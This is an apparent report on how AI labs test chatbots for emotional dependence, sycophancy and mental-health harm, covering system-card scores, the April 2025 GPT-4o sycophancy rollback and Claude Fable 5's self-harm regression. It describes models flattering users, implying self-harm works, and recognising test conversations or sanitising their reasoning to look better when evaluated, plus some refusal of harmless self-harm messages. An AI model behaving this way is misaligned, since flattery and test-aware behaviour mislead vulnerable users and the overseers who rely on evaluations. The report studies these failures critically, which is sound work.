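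The result needs to be replicated. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, which could have affected their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the result held up when the researchers adjusted for this. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

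Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks with people who played word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

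Three weeks may be too short for effects on well-being to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, about a year apart. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants took the second survey. Participants also chose for themselves how much to use the service, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it for comfort.

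### Evidence that chatbots help

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. In the British trial, the warm versions lifted mood more than the cold ones immediately after a conversation, but the benefit faded over the month and didn't improve mental health.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, treats any benefit from companion chatbots as less well established than the short-term relief of symptoms from chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. It also concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups of users but haven't measured how much of it chatbots cause across the population.

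There is too little research to tell whether chatbots benefit older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants in total and found no statistically significant reduction in loneliness. The results were compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a large harm.

Many of the benefits appear within minutes or days, while most of the harms appear over weeks or longer, so both could be real, even for the same person. A lab that judged its chatbot by how users felt at the end of each conversation would mainly see the benefits.

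### Data that only the labs hold

Outside researchers can run good trials on ordinary users, but they can't easily find the people OpenAI is worried about, those who show signs of heightened attachment. At a rate of 0.15%, a study of 625 ChatGPT users would include about one such person, while OpenAI can search its whole user base for them.

Only the labs can follow large numbers of accounts over months to see whether the same people are flagged every week, and only they can use staged releases to test whether a new model causes attachment. They also know, or could find out, how often their detectors are wrong. OpenAI publishes figures on the topics that different age groups discuss, most recently for September 2026, but no comparable figures on attachment.

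A lab can have the data but lack the staff to examine it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

Labs also lack information they would need to identify causes. A chat log doesn't usually show whether a user has stopped seeing friends or was lonely before opening an account. Phang and colleagues could match survey answers to conversations for only about 400 people. OpenAI could invite a much larger sample, including users its detector has flagged, to answer the same questions every few months. It could then let independent researchers compare the answers with those users' ChatGPT use.

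## How do system cards test for emotional dependence, sycophancy and mental-health harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic test for these harms by giving a model difficult conversations and grading its replies, usually with another model. Recent models do very well on single-message tests. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, two recent Claude models responded appropriately only 60% to 69% of the time on their own, and 90% to 94% with the instructions Anthropic adds in its app. Neither lab's tests follow a user for the weeks or months that emotional dependence takes to develop.

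### How OpenAI's test works

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October 2025, introduced two sets of test conversations. The emotional reliance set covers unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, ChatGPT. The mental health set covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI already had two sets on self-harm.

The test has four steps:

1. OpenAI assembles difficult conversations, built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.
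2. The model under test writes a reply to each one.
3. A second model, the grader, compares the reply with OpenAI's policy on the subject.
4. OpenAI reports the share of replies in which the grader found nothing that the policy forbids. It calls this score "not_unsafe".

Suppose a user writes that he has stopped answering his brother's calls because ChatGPT understands him better. A reply agreeing that his brother will never understand him would presumably fail. A warm reply that encouraged him to call his brother would pass, but a dull one that changed the subject probably would too. The score measures how often a model avoids forbidden replies, which is a lower standard than helping the user.

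### Why 97.6% is not a 2.4% failure rate

The version of ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025 scored 97.6% on emotional reliance. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that error rates on them do not represent average use.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 2% of conversations involving attachment are as hard as those in the test, and that the model fails 2.4% of these but only 0.01% of the easier ones. Its overall failure rate would be

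(2% × 2.4%) + (98% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.06%

or roughly one conversation in 1,700. But the score isn't an upper limit on failures either. If the set contains few very long conversations, and the model does worse in those, some users could face a failure rate well above 2.4%.

### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI ran the new tests on both the October model and the version from 15 August, so the comparison uses the same conversations.

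| Test set | August model | October model | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

More than 170 mental-health experts helped OpenAI train ChatGPT for the update, teaching it to recognise distress, respond with care and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI credits them with improving the model's behaviour, but the addendum does not report that they graded replies in these test sets.

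The large improvement on the two new sets partly reflects how OpenAI chose the conversations. A set built around the weaknesses of older models is good for checking whether a lab has fixed them, but it is less likely to cover new weaknesses that the fix introduced. OpenAI's summary of the update reports a smaller improvement, a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of what the company wanted.

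Emotional reliance went from the second-lowest score among the addendum's thirteen categories to the highest. Sycophancy is not one of the thirteen.

### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI said GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. If the emotional reliance test set had stayed the same, a model could have improved on the October score by at most 2.4 percentage points.

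By the time of GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI warned that readers should not generally compare these results with scores in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test conversations change over time. Readers therefore cannot infer a trend from Astra's scores and the 97.6% from October 2025.

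OpenAI instead reruns some earlier models on the current tests. It reported that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether either model is better than the October 2025 model.

OpenAI had good reason to adopt its current, harder test sets. Recent models were scoring close to the maximum on the previous ones, and a test that every model passes can't show which is safest. OpenAI could still compare results over time by running the old and new sets side by side for one release and by retaining a small set that never changes.

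The Astra card also includes tests closer to how these harms arise. In one group, on self-harm and violence, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognise it from the whole conversation. OpenAI ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. Astra improved on every set.

Other tests cover users under 18, for whom OpenAI applies stricter rules on emotional reliance. Under these rules, Astra should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance, though the largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the results apply only when OpenAI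 knows or correctly predicts that a user is under 18.

### Anthropic's three tests for suicide and self-harm

Anthropic varies how much conversation comes before the reply it grades. In a post from December 2025, Anthropic described three kinds of test:

- **Single messages.** Claude answers one message with no earlier context. Some messages show clear risk, some are harmless (such as a question about suicide-prevention research) and some are ambiguous.
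- **Simulated conversations.** Claude talks to an artificial user over several turns. Anthropic checks whether it asks clarifying questions, offers help without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much.
- **Real conversations.** Claude takes over partway through a conversation that a user had with an older model and sent to Anthropic through the feedback button. Claude treats the older model's replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

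| Appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models are within two percentage points of one another on single messages, but the best and worst are 55 points apart on real conversations. A lab that tested only single messages would have had little reason to think that Opus 4.1 had a serious problem.

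The real conversations come from people who chose to send feedback, who may not be typical, and some contain poor replies that a newer model would not have written. Anthropic says the test measures how well Claude recovers from an older model's mistakes, not how often it would respond well from the start.

#### The 2026 results

The mental-health sections of the later system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 report tests with single messages and simulated conversations, but not the real-conversation test. In the simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user whose personality, aims and tactics were described by Anthropic's policy experts. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

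| Model | Single messages, model alone | Simulated conversations, model alone | Simulated conversations, with app instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

The figures for Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's July card and the rest from its September card. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, had mental-health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

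A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but that alone doesn't explain the gap between 99% and 60%. Suppose each conversation contains ten replies, and that Fable 5.1 fails 0.7% of them independently, as it does with single messages. The share of conversations without a failure would be

0.993¹⁰ ≈ 93%

To bring that share down to 60%, about 5% of the model's replies would have to fail, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. So either Claude's replies get worse as a conversation develops, or Anthropic grades long conversations more strictly, or, probably, both. Anthropic's reviewers found that in long conversations on various subjects, Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

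The app's instructions raise Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94%, but other companies that build products on Claude do not automatically get those instructions. A companion app built on Fable 5.1 may therefore behave more like the model that scored 60%, unless the developer has added its own safeguards, as Anthropic encourages.

#### How many conversations stand behind a score

The margins of error are wide because Anthropic seems to use few conversations. If they are 95% margins, as in its December post, then the number behind Fable 5.1's score of 60% is about

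n ≈ 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.14² ≈ 47

With around 50 conversations, a score of 94% means about three failures, and even Fable 5's perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. So the results can't show whether Fable 5.1 is better or worse than Opus 5.

Anthropic would need about 720 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 94%. It could generate these easily, since a model plays the user. But the experts would have to write more scenarios, because running the same few scenarios hundreds of times would mostly measure the same weaknesses again.

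Comparisons over time are also uncertain because Anthropic revises its tests between cards. Opus 4.5 scored 86% on simulated conversations in December 2025 and Opus 5 scored 69% the following July, but changes to the test may account for some or all of the decline. Fable 5's score with the app's instructions rose from 96% in the July card to 100% in the September one, and Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates. Running Opus 4.5 on the current test would show how much of the decline is real.

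#### What expert reviewers found

Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and noticed behavior that a pass rate doesn't show. Opus 5 gave long, roundabout answers that could overwhelm someone in crisis, and it sometimes speculated about which mental illness a user might have. Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards) to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, but sometimes implied that self-harm was an effective way of coping, even while discouraging it.

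For disordered eating, Anthropic publishes scores only for single messages. Fable 5.1 answered 95.7% of the risky messages safely when tested without the app's instructions. The experts reviewed longer conversations by hand and found that the model still tended to calculate calories for people who described restricting their food, usually because it was trying to persuade them to eat more. Anthropic had noted in July that eating-disorder experts advise against emphasising such numbers.

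The reviewers also checked whether Claude promised to be available unconditionally, which could encourage dependence. They found that Opus 5 did this less than Opus 4.8 when users talked about suicide or self-harm. Fable 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to present itself as a confidant to people with eating disorders. The mental-health sections of the two cards do not include a score for emotional dependence, whereas OpenAI's cards do.

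### Testing for sycophancy

Anthropic has tested Claude for sycophancy since 2022. In its main test, an "automated behavioural audit", one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. It might play someone who grows more certain that he has disproved relativity. Another model judges the transcript, and people check a sample of its judgements.

The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, where lower is better. Anthropic published only relative results, so readers can't tell how often any of these models flattered the simulated user.

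The same models did much worse when they continued real conversations in which older Claude models may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 appropriately changed course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select conversations specifically for bad earlier replies, so many may have needed no correction. Even so, Haiku 4.5's higher score suggests that Opus 4.5 missed a good number of chances to change course.

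Anthropic says that it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and that users could find this excessive. It reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks probably lowered that model's score. This may have been sensible, since a chatbot that disputes everything is not much use. But it shows that a lab can accept a lower safety score to make a model more pleasant, and Anthropic had not set a minimum score.

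Anthropic has also released a version of the audit called Petri, which anyone can use to test models from different companies. In November 2025, Anthropic found that its 4.5 models were less sycophantic on Petri than all the other frontier models it tested. Anthropic designed the test and ran the comparison itself, but outsiders can repeat it.

### The tests side by side

The table gives the most informative published result for each test. Neither lab states a pass mark alongside these results. OpenAI says it tests models without its wider safeguards to make sure their underlying behaviour meets "our safety bar", but it does not give a number for that bar. xAI also measures sycophancy, as part of its work on loss of control.

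| Lab and harm | Method | Result | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: emotional reliance | Difficult conversations, graded by a model | 97.6% (GPT-5, October 2025) | Mental-health experts helped improve the model |
| OpenAI: delusions, psychosis and mania | Difficult conversations, graded by a model | 92.6% (GPT-5, October 2025) | Mental-health experts helped improve the model |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance in under-18s | Difficult conversations, with protections for teenagers on | GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol | |
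| Anthropic: suicide and self-harm | Single messages | 99.3% alone, 100% with app instructions (Fable 5.1) | A suicide-prevention association is gathering expert advice |
| Anthropic: suicide and self-harm | Simulated conversations | 60% alone, 94% with app instructions (Fable 5.1) | As above |
| Anthropic: suicide and self-harm | Real conversations, resumed partway | 91% (Opus 4.5) | As above |
| Anthropic: disordered eating | Single messages | 95.7% alone, 99.4% with app instructions (Fable 5.1) | |
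| Anthropic: sycophancy | Automated audit | 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 (4.5 models) | Anyone can run the public version, Petri |
| Anthropic: sycophancy | Real conversations, resumed partway | Changed course in 10% to 37% of cases (4.5 models) | |

OpenAI's 97.6% and Anthropic's 60% can't be used to rank the two companies, because the scores concern different harms and the conversations differ in length, difficulty and grading. Anthropic warns against comparing even its own simulated-conversation scores across subjects, because each subject has its own grading rules. To compare the labs, someone would have to run the same conversations on both companies' models and use the same grader.

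### Graders that the labs built

A grader that applies a lab's policy will miss harms the policy doesn't cover. For example, a chatbot that invites a user to come back and talk more tomorrow probably breaks no rule, even if it repeats the invitation every evening for a year. A lab whose policy ignored this pattern could publish an excellent score even if its chatbot made users emotionally dependent.

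The grader may also share the faults of the model it grades. In Anthropic's sycophancy audit, one model simulates the user and another grades the result. A grader that favors thorough answers could miss the excessive length that human reviewers noticed in Opus 5. Anthropic reduces this danger by having people check the grader, though it did not report in its December post how often they disagreed with it.

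OpenAI has a related problem because it uses the same guidance to teach the model how to respond and to track how well it does, according to the post that accompanied its October addendum. If the guidance contains a mistake, the model will learn it and the test will count it as correct. Using the same guidance is still efficient, and it makes sense to train a model towards the behaviour the lab wants.

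Labs could address much of this by asking independent clinicians to grade a few hundred of the same replies and publishing how often they agreed with the grader. They should report agreement separately for the replies that the grader passed, because when nearly every reply passes, overall agreement can look high even if the grader misses most of the bad ones.

### Conversations that end too soon

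Even a conversation with dozens of exchanges is short compared with a relationship that develops over months. A dependent user may also start a new conversation every day, in which case no single one looks unusual.

OpenAI's safety context, which connects warning signs across conversations, suggests how a better test might work. A model could play a user who returns thirty times and mentions his friends less each time. The grader would read the whole history and assess whether the chatbot detected this change, and whether it encouraged him to see people or acted as a substitute for them. This test would not show what happens to a real person, but it would examine the pattern that makes dependence harmful.

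### Private test sets

OpenAI draws its difficult conversations from real use and has good reasons to keep them private. They may contain intimate details about users. Publishing them would also make it easy for any lab to train a model on the answers, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen the questions.

But because the test conversations are private, outsiders can't tell how hard they are, whether the grader assesses them sensibly, or which languages and kinds of user they include. Anthropic is more specific about its single-message tests, which cover seven languages. A lab could let an independent evaluator inspect the private set and publish a description of it, along with a few invented examples for each harm.

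### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the company will grade, reward or monitor the model. It treats metagaming as a limitation of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and follows security rules. OpenAI did not report the same analysis for its emotional reliance tests, but the problem could easily affect them too.

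Imagine that a model recognises half of its test conversations and responds perfectly in those. If it scores 95% overall, it must be passing only 90% of the conversations it takes to be real:

(50% × 100%) + (50% × 90%) = 95%

Its failure rate with actual users would then be twice the rate measured in the test. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal this. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

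Simulated users may be especially easy for the tested model to recognise, because a model playing someone in distress can sound tidier than a person would. Anthropic's real-conversation test is better in this respect, so its absence from the mental-health sections of the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards is a loss. Labs can also grade conversations after release, when there is no test to recognise. OpenAI says it continues to monitor these categories once a model is in use. If it published failure rates from that monitoring beside the earlier test scores, readers could see how well the tests predict what happens to users.

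## What happens when a model does badly on these tests?

No frontier lab appears to have published what score on a test for emotional dependence, sycophancy or mental-health harm would stop a release. In the two best-documented cases, the lab released the model anyway. OpenAI shipped a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025 despite some testers' unease, then withdrew it within days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after finding that it handled conversations about self-harm worse than an earlier model, and rewrote the instructions in its own app to compensate.

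### The procedure for tracked risks

OpenAI has a written procedure for the risks in its Preparedness Framework. Before running its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which either decides whether the model has reached that capability or asks for deeper research. If the group decides it has, staff write a Safeguards Report covering each way the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or release under different conditions, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

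The group also uses its judgement, so a high score alone doesn't decide the outcome. But somebody has to write down why the model is safe enough. For sycophancy, the nearest equivalent is the promises OpenAI made in May 2025, after the GPT-4o episode.

| | Cyberattacks (a Tracked Category) | Sycophancy (promises of May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the alarm | A score set before the test | Proxy measurements or testers' impressions, with no stated level |
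| Who reviews it | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's safety review, which would formally consider behaviour |
| What OpenAI must then do | Show that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Block the launch |
| What OpenAI publishes | Test results and its reasons for releasing | Known limitations of each update |

The Preparedness Framework also wouldn't normally apply to a change in a chatbot's personality. It covers every new frontier model, but covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A model can become much more flattering without becoming more capable, and OpenAI finished releasing such an update ten days after it published this version of the framework.

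### An inconclusive result on manipulation

The compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for regulators includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, and Claude Fable 5.1 may have reached it. A model meets this threshold, called Tier 2, if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships and exploit people's trust. In Anthropic's simulated test campaigns, a version of Fable 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range associated with Tier 2.

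Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive and released the model on 1 September 2026. It said that the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart, and that the campaign's targets were simulated. Both are fair criticisms, but they are also reasons to doubt a reassuring result, and Anthropic knew about the simulated targets before it ran the test. OpenAI took the opposite approach to uncertainty a month earlier, when it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability.

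A threshold helps only if the lab has decided in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. For example, Anthropic could have promised to treat a model as Tier 2 until a trial with real people showed otherwise.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with GPT-4o. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. In the second and much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it disclosed that some testers had noticed a problem before launch. Willison (2025), a programmer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a system outage.

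The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

#### What changed in training

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the weight given to each signal shapes the model's personality.

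The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each reply as

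score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

where w is the weight on user feedback. A candid reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The two replies tie when w is one third. Below that, training favours candour, and above it, flattery. If three separate changes each moved 12% of the weight to user feedback, each would look harmless when tested alone. Combined, they would bring w to 36%:

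candid reply: 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

flattering reply: 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.9 ≈ 0.71

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. But the example suggests why a lab has to test the combined model for sycophancy, even if it has already tested each component.

#### Why the update passed

OpenAI's automated tests of the model, including those on behaviour, generally had good results. The A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of people using the old one, also looked good. However, none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to imitate the user), but that work was not yet part of the release process.

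The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If people like being flattered, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the test. The test could show that training had made the model more pleasing to users, but not whether that was good for them.

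The people who tested the model by hand did better. In these sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec describes. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style, but several thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over those impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

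OpenAI's mistake is easier to understand because the testers had reported only a vague feeling, which is weak evidence. A lab that stopped every launch because a few people felt uneasy would rarely launch anything. But OpenAI could have delayed for a few days and asked the testers to find examples. A specific example of the model praising a terrible decision would have been much harder for user ratings to outweigh.

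#### How fast OpenAI withdrew it

The withdrawal was complete about five days after the release began. The dates below come from OpenAI's second account and from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
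| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its written instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version back, and paying users are due to follow later that day |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

This is a good record for monitoring after release, but sycophancy was unusually easy to monitor because anyone could see it in a single reply and post a screenshot. Emotional dependence would not have shown up over a weekend, and the people affected might have had no complaints.

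#### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good.

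It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates. The first account also included plans to let users choose between personalities and to put more weight on long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's promise to block launches is somewhat at odds with its Preparedness Framework, which requires a risk to be measurable before it can become a Tracked Category. In making the promise, OpenAI accepted that it should sometimes stop a launch over a problem it could not measure well. If testers' impressions are enough to block a flattering model, weak measurement is not a convincing reason to have no rule about dependence.

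But the promise is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how serious the problem must be or who can overrule them. The public may also never learn that a launch was blocked.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic reported in Fable 5's system card that the model did worse than an earlier model in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. It published this result before anyone else found it.

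| Model | Appropriate responses, model alone | With the app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not available in the app |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available in the app |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so the difference between 58% and 54% is probably noise. Even the fall from Mythos Preview's 70% could be due to chance, given the wide margins of error. But Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which makes the regression more believable.

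The experts' most noticeable complaint was that the new model suggested physical sensations as substitutes for self-harm more often than Mythos Preview did. Clinicians dispute this advice, and research has not shown that it reduces the urge to self-harm. The new model was also more likely to describe a user's distress as a condition, such as depression, that the user had not mentioned. Both models sometimes agreed, about equally often, that self-harm works as a way of coping or that avoiding professional help was reasonable. The experts found one improvement. When users made hopeless statements, such as that nothing would ever change, the new model was better at acknowledging their feelings without agreeing with the statements.

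#### Fixing the instructions first

Before launch, Anthropic updated the app's system prompt, the instructions that Claude receives before every conversation, to address each of these problems. With the new instructions, Claude suggested substitutes and made unrequested diagnoses less often. The instructions only partly stopped it from endorsing a user's reluctance to seek help, and had less effect on its tendency to describe self-harm as effective.

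Anthropic (2026) described the outcome slightly differently in two parts of the card. In the executive summary, it wrote that the new instructions had "largely dealt with" the problems and that it was working on them in training. In the detailed section, it called a training fix for the most stubborn problem "a consideration for future model releases". Someone who read only the summary would expect a firmer commitment and better results than the detailed section supports.

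Releasing Fable 5 was still defensible with respect to people who use Anthropic's app. With the instructions in place, it scored 96% and Opus 4.8 scored 85%, so holding it back would have left those users with a model that did worse on this test. People who reach Claude without those instructions got no such improvement from the new model.

The extra caution also led Fable 5 to refuse some harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm, though only 0.45% of them, or about one in 220. It refused none without the instructions. Messages like these might come from a worried parent or a student writing about prevention.

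#### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with almost the same result, 60% by itself and 94% with the app's instructions. Anthropic found that the new model suggested substitutes for self-harm less often but still tended to describe self-harm as effective, and that it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. Anthropic rewrote the app's instructions again, and again they only partly worked. A weakness present in Mythos Preview had persisted through two further releases.

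One can disagree with Anthropic about how bad this weakness is. The statements came in replies that also discouraged self-harm and pointed users to human support, and someone in distress may trust a reply more if it admits what they already believe. Anthropic considers the statements undesirable in any context. A lower score on this test can therefore reflect disagreement about what good care is, as well as a failure to provide it. Only evidence about what happens to users could settle that disagreement.

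Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November, five months after Fable 5 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A much higher score without the app's instructions would be the best sign that training had fixed the problem. If Anthropic still uses about 50 conversations, a model would need to score roughly 80% for its lead over Fable 5.1 to be clearly more than chance.

### People who use Claude through other companies

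Companies whose software sends messages to Claude through Anthropic's API do not automatically get the app's instructions. Anthropic encourages but does not require them to add comparable safeguards.

Suppose that a quarter of difficult conversations about self-harm take place in other companies' products, and that none of those companies adds any safeguards. Using Fable 5.1's scores, the failures in every 100 such conversations would be

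75 in Anthropic's app × 6% = 4.5

25 in other products × 40% = 10

About 69% of the failures would then happen outside the app. The real share is unknown, and many developers probably add instructions. But a company selling an AI companion may have more users in distress than Anthropic does, and less money to protect them.

Anthropic handles some other risks more strictly. Its usage policy requires companies that serve children to adopt additional safeguards. For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic runs classifiers, small models that scan conversations for a particular kind of content. When a classifier detects a dangerous request sent through the API, it blocks the request by default, whatever the developer's instructions. Anthropic can therefore attach a safeguard to the model itself when it considers a risk serious enough.

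Blocking would be a poor response to someone who is suicidal, and the same instructions might not suit both a crisis service and a novelist's writing tool. Anthropic could instead switch on its self-harm instructions for all consumer products and let developers apply for an exemption. Developers can already copy these instructions because Anthropic publishes its app's system prompts. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, the instructions also address dependence by telling Claude not to thank users for confiding in it, try to prompt another message or act as their only friend.

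Instructions are quick to change, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's in an evening. But a lab can also change them again after it publishes its test results. Anthropic notes that Fable 5's scores in the app apply only to early June 2026, so they may not apply to later versions of the app.

### Safeguards in the product

Labs have added other safeguards to their products, some of which also help when a model's own reply is poor. Much more has been published about what these safeguards do than about whether they work.

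#### Crisis detection and referral

ChatGPT and Claude both direct people in crisis to human help. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT refers users who express suicidal intent to a crisis service, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. Separate classifiers block replies that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who haven't logged in.

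In Anthropic's app, a classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and, when it finds them, displays a banner with ways to get help. The contacts in the banner come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified list of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The classifier also responds to fiction about suicide, so some novelists will see the banner when they don't need help.

Neither company reported in these posts how many people contact a helpline after seeing the referral, or whether they are safer as a result. Anthropic could learn part of this by counting clicks on the banner. ThroughLine might be able to report, without naming anyone, how many of those clicks led to a conversation with a counsellor.

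OpenAI acknowledged two ways its protections fail. They become less reliable in long conversations, so ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. The classifiers also sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. Because OpenAI's first measures focused on self-harm, ChatGPT could miss other emergencies. OpenAI's example is a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes he can drive around the clock.

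False alarms do more harm when the response is more intrusive. A needless police visit could be frightening or dangerous, whereas a needless banner only distracts the user for a moment. OpenAI lets a small team of reviewers read conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, and may tell the police if the threat is imminent. As of August 2025, it did not report users at risk of harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. That choice could lead to a death in some cases. But if people expected ChatGPT to call the police, many of those at risk might stop mentioning suicide to it, and would then get no referral.

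OpenAI was also considering a less drastic option, in which users could choose in advance a friend or relative for ChatGPT to contact in a severe case. This would preserve the user's choice, but it would do little for people who have nobody to name.

#### Routing to another model

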